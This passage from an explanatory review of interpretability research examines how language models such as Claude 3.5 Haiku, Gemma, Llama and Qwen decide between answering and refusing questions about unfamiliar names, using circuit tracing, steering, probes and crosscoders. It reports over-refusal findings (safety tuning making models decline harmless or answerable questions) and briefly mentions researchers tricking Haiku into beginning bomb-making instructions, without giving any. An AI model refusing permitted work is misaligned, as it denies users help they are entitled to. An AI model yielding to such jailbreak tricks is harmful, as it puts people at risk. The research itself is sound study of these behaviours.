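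The researchers named the "can't answer" features after the text they fire on, in which the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information. The label for the unfamiliar-name features is less certain. These features fire consistently on last names, and the researchers inferred from their place in the circuit that they represent unfamiliarity.

Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features start out active in any dialogue, whatever the question, because dialogue features connect directly to them. This is why the refusal is called a default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more broadly that refusing to answer is Claude's default behavior. The evidence is a pattern of connections on a few prompts. Counting how often the features are active across many dialogues would test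 the claim more directly. Lindsey and colleagues ran such a count for a feature in another model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal, and found it active in all 100 short dialogues they tried.

### Michael Jordan: switching the default off

If the "can't answer" features are active by default, something has to suppress them before Haiku can answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku the same question about Michael Jordan, and it answered "Basketball". In the graph, features specific to Jordan activate a group of known-entity and known-answer features, which fire when a user asks the assistant about something it has probably learned about. Both the Jordan features and this group inhibit the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features also promote the word "Basketball", as does the general sports pathway, which promotes sports of all kinds.

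Each group can be partly active. On the Jordan question, the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" groups were at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin question. On the Batkin question, the known-answer group was at 28% of its Jordan level, but Haiku still declined. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the balance between the groups, and weak activity in the known-answer group is not enough to produce an answer.

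To test the circuit, the researchers changed the activation of one group at a time in the real model. The strengths below are multiples of the group's ordinary activation. A strength of 0 would switch the group off, and a negative strength makes its activation negative, which never happens in normal use. The probabilities come from the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Likely first words of the reply |
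|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | – | apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "can't answer" | −10 | chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | known-answer | +5 | chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | unfamiliar-name | −20 | chess 88%, apology about 1% |
| Jordan | none | – | basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "can't answer" | +20 | apology 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | known-answer | −20 | 91% for words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
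| Jordan | unfamiliar-name | +20 | basketball 99% |

Most rows are consistent with the circuit. Raising the known-answer features on the Batkin question reduced the other two groups of features to less than a third of their usual level, and Haiku named a sport at random. Lowering the known-answer features on the Jordan question made Haiku produce words of doubt, though it normally answers that question correctly.

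In the last row, the unfamiliar-name features were set to twenty times their ordinary activation. If these features add to the "can't answer" features, this should have made Haiku hesitate about Jordan. It still answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features stayed at about 8% of their Batkin level. According to the researchers, stronger activation broke the model before it produced a refusal. They list this as a case where the graph does not match the model, possibly because the transcoder learned a different mechanism from the real one. The features may also be mislabeled and represent something closer to "a surname" than "a name I don't know". Either way, the result is the opposite of what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, where adding the unknown direction easily produced refusals and adding the known direction did little.

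The matching test on Batkin is also hard to interpret. Setting the unfamiliar-name features to −20 reduced the "can't answer" features to 7%, even though the dialogue that supposedly keeps them active was still there. The drop could mean that the default is weak without an unfamiliar name, but a value so far below zero also subtracts from the features downstream, in addition to removing support. Setting the group to zero would have better shown how much the dialogue features contribute by themselves.

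Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths they needed were high compared with the features' normal activity, and conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. The smallest change in the table is five times the ordinary level. The high strengths matter because, in Che and Li's results for Gemma, a latent that produced many refusals at extreme values had almost no effect at values it reaches on ordinary prompts. The Haiku experiments establish that these groups can change the reply, but not how much of the difference between Batkin and Jordan each group causes in normal operation.

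### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy: a name without a paper

The sport questions compare an invented person with a world-famous one. Haiku was then asked to name one paper by each of two real researchers, so it could recognize a name and still get the answer wrong.

One was Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Haiku apologized and replied that it could not confidently name a paper of his. The graph resembled Batkin's: dialogue features and two unfamiliar-name features activated the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active. The researchers then turned the known-answer features on:

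- At a strength of +5, the reply described Batson as a researcher with several papers, in areas like computer science, but still declined to cite a specific title.
- At +15, Haiku called him an American author and credited him with a work called "The Batson Principle", about ethics in business.

With the milder intervention, Haiku no longer opened with an apology, and it made some vague claims, but it withheld the one fact the user had asked for. Checking only the first word would have missed this abstention, which applied to a single claim partway through the reply.

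The other researcher was Andrej Karpathy, who is well known for his work on deep learning. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognized Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed the refusal even though the model had no reliable answer. A well-known deep learning paper was a sensible guess once the refusal was suppressed.

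To test this, they reduced the known-answer features, to as low as −10. The other two groups became more active, and eventually Haiku declined and asked which area the user had in mind. In the same reply, it described Karpathy as the author of many influential papers on deep learning. The intervention changed whether Haiku would name a paper but left its general knowledge of Karpathy intact.

The Karpathy case supports the idea that a familiar name can suppress a refusal that should have happened. It is less clear that Haiku lacked the knowledge, because in one reply printed in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* it first names the wrong paper, then corrects itself and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. Anthropic's summary describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about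 the person, which is too strong for Karpathy. His case may be partly a failure to retrieve the right paper, and if so, the best reply would have been the correct title rather than a refusal.

It is also a single example. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether the circuit reflects awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess, based on the name, about what it is likely to know. They conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for this.

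### Evidence from open models

Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers must look for a similar circuit in other models. Much of the open work has tested the method on different behaviors. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, hosts a joint report on replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examined a known mechanism for comparing numbers. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma. Three of them ask for Michael Jordan's sport, in English, French and Spanish, and none involve an invented name. The English and Arabic experiment on Gemma 2 2B did use one, Michael Batkin, but only with a base model, which cannot reveal a default refusal.

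Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision itself in ten open chat models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They used a different method and did not set out to replicate the Haiku circuit. For each question, they compared the highest score among tokens that begin an answer with the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

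If $\Delta$ is zero or above, the model leans towards answering. The questions included some with no known answer and others whose supporting passage was missing. On average, $\Delta$ was zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

They then worked out how much each attention head and MLP contributed to $\Delta$. Contributions towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of a model's layers, both when it abstained and when it answered a question it should have declined. Components that promote abstention acted mostly after that, and were often too weak to reverse the total. When they multiplied the outputs of the answer-promoting components by 10 or more, wrongful abstention almost disappeared. The models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the outputs of the abstention-promoting components were multiplied by as much as 1,000.

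In these ten models, a push towards answering builds up first and abstention is a late correction, whereas in Haiku recognition overrides a default refusal. Both findings can be true, because "default" in the Haiku study means that dialogue features activate the "can't answer" features, not that refusal appears in earlier layers. Haiku may also have had more training to decline. Still, the results from the ten models suggest that a default refusal may not be a general property of chat models.

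*Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. A circuit linking the two could therefore fail at the link even if the recognition signal is intact.

### From the first word to the tenth claim

The Batkin graph explains why the reply begins with "I", which is most of what one wants to know for a short question. Nguyen and colleagues found that the sign of $\Delta$, measured before the first token, matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases, though they say they only partly characterized what happens during generation.

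All four Haiku prompts ask for a single fact, so how the model would handle a request for a paragraph about Marek Oldenby has to be inferred. If the reply opens with "Marek", the "can't answer" features could be active at that point but outweighed by features that promote starting the paragraph, much as the sports features could have outweighed them on the Batkin question. Any refusal would then have to come later in the reply.

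Suppose the model has written nine invented claims about an athlete and begun the tenth with "He retired in". The text is still part of a dialogue, so the dialogue features may still be supporting the "can't answer" features. But the nine claims read like facts about a real athlete, and they might activate known-entity features that the name alone did not. The Haiku graphs don't show which effect would be larger.

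Being partway through a sentence may also make it harder for a model to abstain. In a separate experiment, the researchers tricked Haiku into starting to explain how to make a bomb. Anthropic reports that features promoting grammar and consistency kept the explanation going, and that Haiku refused only after finishing a sentence. That was a refusal on safety grounds, but if similar features hinder refusals for lack of knowledge, a model would be more likely to abstain between claims than in the middle of one, such as after the words "He retired in".

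Recognizing a name would help even less with a biography of Karpathy. The model knows only some facts about him, so a signal that stays high throughout because his name is familiar can't determine which claims to leave out. To do that, the known-answer features would have to respond to each claim as the model reaches it, and the Karpathy question gives some reason to doubt that they are that precise.

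Tracing this directly would be difficult with the original method, which handles one output token at a time and prompts of up to about a hundred tokens. If a model omits a birth date without saying so, the graph also has no token to start from. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) partly gets around the length limit by merging the graphs for individual tokens into one graph for a whole reply. It applies this to replies of up to 300 tokens from small open models to people disclosing suicidal thoughts. The merged graphs show which concepts recur across a reply, but not what caused it. For a biography, they could show whether the "can't answer" features stay active beyond the opening. Testing whether those features can still stop a false claim would require changing them partway through the paragraph.

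## Steering tests of whether detecting an unknown entity causes refusal

Researchers have made both Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions about famous people by strengthening internal signals far beyond their normal levels. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on the 2B chat version of Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues had steered easily. The model's activations separated invented names from real ones almost perfectly, but strengthening the signals that distinguished them rarely made the model decline.

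### Six ways to detect an invented name

Galeone and colleagues asked 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matching questions about real things. They found the difference in six places:

| Detector | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | layer 5 onwards | AUC 1.000 |
| One attention head | layer 9 | AUC 1.000 |
| Uncertainty among the top five next tokens | layer 25 | AUC 0.913 |
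| One MLP neuron | layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One SAE latent | layer 22 | fires on 88% of invented names and no real ones |
| Length of the name's input vector | before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

The perfect AUC may partly reflect how the names are spelled, since names like "Norlandia" and "Karvistan" are easy to spot as invented. The input vector in the last row depends only on the name's tokens, before any computation by the model, yet the vector's length alone gives the right answer 83% of the time. The attention head also separated common from obscure real entities, with an AUC of 0.993, and spelling explains that result less well.

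*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) controls for wording more strictly. Kazei trained classifiers on only the question and its category, then measured how much accuracy a probe added to theirs. In predicting whether Gemma 2 2B would decline a question or answer it wrongly, the probe added 16.3 percentage points. So the activations contain information about upcoming refusals beyond what the wording provides.

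Galeone and colleagues then tried to turn detection into refusal:

- They amplified the SAE latent by up to 50 times. Refusals did not change, and the model lost two correct answers about real things.
- They switched off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups. The model's behavior did not change.
- They added the difference between the average activations for invented and real names. The model declined less often and invented more answers.
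- They added a direction built from cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", at layers 20 to 25. On 100 questions about invented things, the share of made-up answers fell from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 real questions.

The last result is a sizable effect, so "failed control" is a fair description of only the first three attempts.

### What the angle between two directions shows

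To explain these results, the researchers measured the angle between directions that detect invented names and a direction that produces refusals. They used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the magnitude expected by chance is about 1/48, or 0.02.

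They built the refusal direction from the model's output matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's vector to the final activation makes that token more likely. They averaged the vectors for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", then subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built one detection direction the same way, averaging the vectors for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" and subtracting the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The other detection direction was the difference between average activations, which doesn't require choosing words.

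The detection direction built from words had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, and the one built from activations had a cosine of −0.06. The two detection directions had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, although both separated invented names from real ones almost perfectly. Across four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the cosine between the two word-based directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

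The choice of words could produce most of that 0.12. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. Suppose that the vectors for different words all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each shared word then contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05, with a plus or minus sign, and the cosine is

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.05 - 0.05}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11$$

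This calculation is rough because real word vectors are not exactly at right angles. But it would explain why the cosine is so stable across models, and why it is nearly the same in the base version of Gemma 2 2B (0.1197) and the chat version (0.1200). The researchers used the same words every time.

Detection could also cause refusal even if the cosine between their directions is low or zero, because later layers can read one direction and write along another. In the circuit proposed for Haiku, for example, the unfamiliar-name features act through separate "can't answer" features. The cosine doesn't test such intermediate steps.

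Galeone and colleagues deny that the cosine predicts whether researchers can steer a behavior. One of their reasons involves the code-block markers that Gemma puts around JSON, a format for structured data. A single direction both detects these markers and, when added, removes them from every reply. A second detection direction, built from activations, is almost at right angles to the first, so a behavior can be easy to steer even when the cosine is low. Llama 3.2 1B is another counterexample, because it declined every question about an invented name despite a cosine of only 0.20.

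Another proposed test is whether the direction that controls a behavior also detects it. The formatting direction detects formatting with an AUC of about 1, but the refusal direction separates invented from real names with an AUC of only about 0.7.

### Copying the name and rotating the direction

The researchers suggest that a tendency to copy the name overwhelms the detection signal. At the last layer, "Nor" is the most likely next token after the question about Norlandia, with a probability of about 99%. The part of the activation outside the detection direction is typically about 12 times as large as the part along it. Removing the part along the detection direction hardly changed the prediction.

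But the imbalance is even greater for real names, and the model usually answers questions about those correctly, so copying alone can't explain why it invents answers. The model can also still abstain in a reply that starts with "Nor", as in "Norlandia is a fictional country".

As a partial repair, they rotated the word-based detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos(15^{\circ})\, d_{\text{det}} + \sin(15^{\circ})\, d_{\text{ref}\perp}$$

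Here $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to $d_{\text{det}}$. The weights are 0.97 and 0.26, which raise the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37. They tested the result on 115 further questions:

| Questions | Declined without steering | Declined with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with subtler inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora" | 13% | 60% |
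| 55 about real things | 0% | 1.8% (one question) |

Steering with the rotated direction is useful, with one false positive. It is less clear that the rotation causes the improvement, because the table compares it only with no steering. In a preliminary test on 20 invented names, the model declined 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, so the two directions differed by one question. Most of the gain may come from adding almost any direction that favors cautious openings.

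### Why one Gemma study succeeded and another failed

The conflicting experiments used the same chat model but changed it in different ways. In a third test, on Gemma, Kazei trained a probe to separate upcoming refusals from wrong answers, then added the probe's direction to the model's activations once, just before the reply.

| Direction | Where | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues: unknown-entity latent | layer 15, end of name to end of prompt | about 2 times the activation's length | almost every question declined |
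| Galeone and colleagues: SAE latent for invented names | layer 22 | up to 50 times the latent's own level | no change |
| Galeone and colleagues: cautious opening words | layers 20 to 25 | 15 units at each layer | made-up answers fell from 70% to 40% |
| Kazei: refusal probe | layer 19, last token of prompt | 0.31 and 0.92 times the activation's length | 30% and 40% of wrong answers became refusals |

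The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that the studies steered at different strengths. Galeone and colleagues added 15 units at each of six layers. They estimate that 15 units is about a fifth of the activation's length, while Kazei's measurement at layer 19 puts it at about a twentieth. Either fraction is far below the strength that Ferrando and colleagues used. Che and Li found that the unknown-entity latent has almost no effect on abstention at values it reaches naturally, so Ferrando and colleagues' success may depend on a strength that Galeone and colleagues never tried. However, strength can't fully explain the difference, because Kazei's smaller push converted 30% of the wrong answers to refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions of the same length. His test used only 30 questions.

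The layer could matter just as much. Two of the attention heads that carry a name's attributes forward are in layers 18 and 20, so changing the name's representation at layer 15 can alter what they carry. A change at layer 22 comes after both heads, and only three layers remain in which it could affect the first word of the reply. The SAE latent at layer 22 might therefore respond to an unfamiliar name too late to influence the answer, even if earlier signals of unfamiliarity do influence it.

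The choice of latent is another possible explanation. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave latents in Gemma 2 two scores, both based on the tokens that a latent's decoder vector promotes most. The input score measures how often the latent fires on those tokens, and the output score measures how much more likely they become when the latent is turned up. One early latent fires on the word "primary", but turning it up produced no sensible text about anything primary, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A late latent for "hair" made the model write fluently about a girl's hair when turned up.

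Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores were high in the last third, while both were low in the middle layers. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

This fits the failure at layer 22, where many latents drive the output but Galeone and colleagues picked one for what it detects. It fits the success at layer 15 less well, because that latent lies in the middle layers, where output scores are usually low. But the output score only measures whether a latent promotes its own top tokens after a neutral phrase such as "In my experience,". A latent that leads to refusal through several later steps could therefore have a low score.

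Kazei found that two probes in Qwen3-1.7B had similar accuracy but very different effects when used for steering. He trained the same probe on the final activation before and after the model rescales it, and the accuracies were 88.9% and 89.4%. Steering along the first probe at 0.9 times the activation's length made 41% of wrong answers open like a refusal, while the second did so for 92%. An SAE latent that promotes the word "As" had a stronger effect at a smaller steering strength. At 0.3 times the activation's length, it changed 91% of the openings, compared with 35% for the second probe.

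"As" matters because Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". But changing the opening often didn't produce a refusal. When asked who directed *Emilia Pérez*, the model wrongly named Luis Llosa. After steering, it began "As of 2024" and wrongly named Miguel Ángel Martínez instead. Only about 30% of the steered replies ended as refusals, while forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the activations, produced refusals 37% of the time.

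The direction therefore seems to determine how the model opens its answer rather than whether it abstains, a difference that would matter even more in paragraph-length answers. The direction may also have little to do with names, because all 147 of Qwen's ordinary refusals came in response to questions about events after its training cutoff.

An experiment could separate these explanations by testing the layer-15 latent, the layer-22 latent and the difference between average activations on the same questions, with the same judge. Researchers would add each direction at the name, at the end of the prompt or at both, varying the strength from ordinary values to twice the activation's length, and would do the same with random directions of equal length. If the layer-22 latent produced refusals at high strength, differences in strength would explain most of the conflict. If it produced none at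 any strength, the researchers could add the layer-15 direction at layer 22 to see whether the problem was the latent or the layer.

A steering test would show what can cause a refusal, but not whether detection normally causes one. To test that, researchers could copy the activation at an unknown entity's name to a known entity's name, at its natural strength, and measure how far the activation at the end of the prompt moves along a refusal direction. They would then repeat the copy while holding that movement at zero. If detection causes refusal through this direction, the model should no longer refuse.

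### Neurons linked to wrong answers

A model might also register that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway, because a tendency to satisfy the user outweighs the warning. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, report a small set of neurons that may contribute to such a tendency. A neuron here is one number inside an MLP, which the MLP multiplies by a fixed vector and adds to its output. They measured each neuron's share of that output at token $t$:

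$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

where $h_t$ is the MLP's whole output and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part from neuron $j$.

They had six models answer trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly rather than declining to answer. They averaged each neuron's share over the words of the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a classifier on these averages to recognize the wrong answers, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, fewer than one in a thousand, are the H-neurons.

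On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Results varied much more on questions about things that don't exist. Accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

To test the neurons' effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as cats having feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, drop a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers call this over-compliance. There were exceptions to the trend. For example, as the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B dropped correct answers that users doubted more often at first, then less often.

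These tests cover a wide range of behavior, but none directly measures whether a model refuses to answer about an unfamiliar name because it lacks knowledge, though the tests with false premises come closest. Following text in the prompt isn't always a fault, since users often want the model to do that. The scaling curves show only the H-neurons, so changing the same number of other neurons might have the same effect.

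Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. In Gemma 3 4B, four to nine neurons per dataset again predicted wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.811 on general trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on web questions.

The evidence did not support the claim that these particular neurons are special. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty favors keeping one and dropping the rest, and which one the classifier keeps can depend on small differences in the data. Of 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, two selections shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three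 datasets. Yet a classifier trained on trivia reached an AUC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, which suggests that the information is spread over many interchangeable neurons.

Cavus and colleagues switched off nine H-neurons in Gemma, which lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the H-neurons. They treat this as confirmation that the group has a causal effect, and the difference from normal accuracy is statistically significant. But the result doesn't show that the neurons control over-compliance, because the scoring counted an explicit refusal as a wrong answer. The drop could mean that the model abstained more often or that it recalled fewer facts.

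## What fine-tuning reuses and what it adds

Chat training seems to reuse the base model's recognition signal, since latents from the base version of Gemma 2 can change refusals in the chat version. Training a model to abstain could change any of three things:

- **The recognition signal.** "Marek Oldenby" registers more clearly as unfamiliar.
- **The link from that signal to declining.** The name registers as before, but now leads to "I don't know".
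- **A general readiness to decline.** The model turns down more questions of every kind.

All three would produce more refusals on short questions about invented people, but their side effects would differ. If the model became more ready to decline in general, it would also refuse some questions about Michael Jordan that it would otherwise answer correctly. A clearer recognition signal should not have that effect.

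### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can reveal latents that appear only after chat training, because it fits one dictionary to a base model and its chat version together. Both models read the same text $x$, and the crosscoder gives each latent a single activation $f_j(x)$ but two decoder vectors, one for each model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

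If only the chat model uses a latent, its base vector should have almost no length. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A latent with equal lengths scores 0.5. One with lengths of 1 and 0.1 scores 0.95, and anything above 0.9 counts as chat-only.

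Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original method of training crosscoders exaggerates the number of chat-only latents. Its penalty on long decoder vectors can shrink a latent's base-model vector to zero even when the base model has the concept. They replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active latents, about 100 per token. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134, in a dictionary of 73,728 latents.

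Four of the 134 concern missing or wrong information:

| Label | Fires on | Share of activations on chat formatting markers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundaries | questions that need information the model can't access | 39% |
| Missing information | requests that leave out something the model needs | 25% |
| False information (first latent) | false statements by the user | 16% |
| False information (second latent) | false statements by the user | 48% |

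The knowledge-boundary latent seems to respond to whether a question requires up-to-date information, rather than to unfamiliar names. In the published examples, it activates on "What is the current Gold price?" and on a question about how the Giants played yesterday, but not on "What determines the current Gold price?" or "Who are the Giants?" The names are equally familiar in each pair.

None of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues describe detects unfamiliar names. This fits the evidence that chat training reuses the base model's name recognition and adds other reasons for declining to answer. The support is weak because they examined one layer and described only some of the latents. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires on different text.

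A comparison of other base and chat models points the same way. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied activations between true and false statements to find where Llama 3.1 8B stores the relevant facts. The maps for the base and chat versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, and activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the chat model. But the direction for refusing harmful requests changed. The chat model's direction worked in the base model, while the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the chat model. Post-training thus seems to preserve knowledge but change how the model declines, at least for safety refusals.

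### Tuning models to refuse

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine whether knowledge refusals work like safety refusals. They trained the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse for lack of knowledge and then trained them to refuse for safety, which gave them six models including the originals. The order of training mattered. The tuned Llama refused 75% of harmless prompts that merely sound alarming when safety came first, compared with 15% when knowledge came first.

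They also tested versions with only one kind of training. Their results on trivia questions help separate a general readiness to decline from something more selective:

| Model | Refusal training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| | knowledge only | 52% | 9% | 40% |
| | safety only | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| | knowledge, then safety | 57% | 12% | 30% |
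| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| | knowledge only | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| | safety only | 39% | 21% | 40% |
| | knowledge, then safety | 45% | 12% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| | knowledge only | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| | safety only | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| | knowledge, then safety | 67% | 9% | 24% |

Safety training made all three models decline more trivia questions, although its purpose was to teach them which requests are harmful. In Llama, correct answers fell by almost as much as refusals rose, as one would expect from a general tendency to decline. Conversely, knowledge training alone raised refusals of harmful instructions in every model, for example from 21% to 31% in Llama.

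But a general tendency to decline can't explain the rows with both kinds of training. Wrong answers fell by 19 percentage points in Qwen and 11 in Gemma, while correct answers fell by less than one point in each. If training had only made these models decline more often on all questions, they would have lost correct and wrong answers roughly in proportion. Training must have tied declining to some signal of whether the model can answer correctly. That signal need not be entity recognition, since a model can also get facts wrong about a familiar name, and refusal tuning may affect those errors differently.

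In other models, fine-tuning is less selective and also makes them decline answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer from retrieved documents and their own knowledge, includes a 3-billion-parameter model called Trust-Align. Fine-tuning raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Part of the change came from the prompt template. With that template and no fine-tuning, the original Qwen2.5 model scored about 76% on both measures. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which learned to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, even if it knows the answer.

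There is weak evidence that training can also strengthen an internal signal. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, and compared them with classifiers that saw only the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes were 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the classifiers, at least twice the margin for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. But the models differ in many other ways, and comparing Llama before and after that stage would give much better evidence.

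### The direction that two kinds of refusal share

For their internal measurements, Son and colleagues wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts. One set asks how to find a phone number for each of these:

- a character called Zane Carter in a novel (knowledge refusal)
- Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building (safety refusal)
- the Library of Congress (control for the knowledge refusal)
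- the building's management office (control for the safety refusal)

The comparison includes only sets in which all six models refused the first two requests and answered the other two. This makes the comparison clean, but it also means tuning had not changed whether the models refused any of these prompts. The before-and-after results therefore concern how a model represents requests it already refused, and can't show how training creates a new refusal.

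At the last token of each prompt, the researchers subtracted the control's activation from the refused prompt's activation, then averaged over the sets:

$$d^{K} = \text{mean}\left(h^{\text{knowledge refusal}} - h^{\text{control}}\right) \qquad d^{S} = \text{mean}\left(h^{\text{safety refusal}} - h^{\text{control}}\right)$$

The alignment is the cosine between $d^K$ and $d^S$, measured at the layer where it is highest, between a quarter and halfway through the model. A probe was also trained to separate one kind of refusal from its controls and then tested on the other kind, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The arrows in the table show the change after tuning.

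| Model | Alignment | Safety probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.59 → 0.60 |

A cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 is very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, and two newer models gave similar values. This suggests that both kinds of refusal use a common direction that existed before the extra tuning. The researchers also report that each normalized direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common axis. That axis is halfway between the two directions, so these numbers follow from the cosine by trigonometry and add no independent evidence.

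Part of the alignment may come from the prompts. The instructions for writing control prompts favored public institutions and official contacts in both cases, so both subtractions may partly capture whether the target is official. Many knowledge prompts also concern sensitive topics, such as surveillance or malware, so a model might refuse some of them partly for safety reasons.

A safety probe classifies knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, about as well as it classifies safety prompts. A knowledge probe is 95% to 96% accurate on knowledge prompts but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared direction, while knowledge refusals also involve features of their own. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge probe learned to detect fictional targets, an easy cue that the safety prompts lack. A threshold that doesn't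 suit the new prompts may also contribute, since accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC does not.

### "Commit, then specify"

Son and colleagues propose that the shared direction first determines that a model will refuse, and the model's last layers then specify the reason. To see which words each direction promotes, they translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary tokens. The shared direction promotes "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two refusal directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

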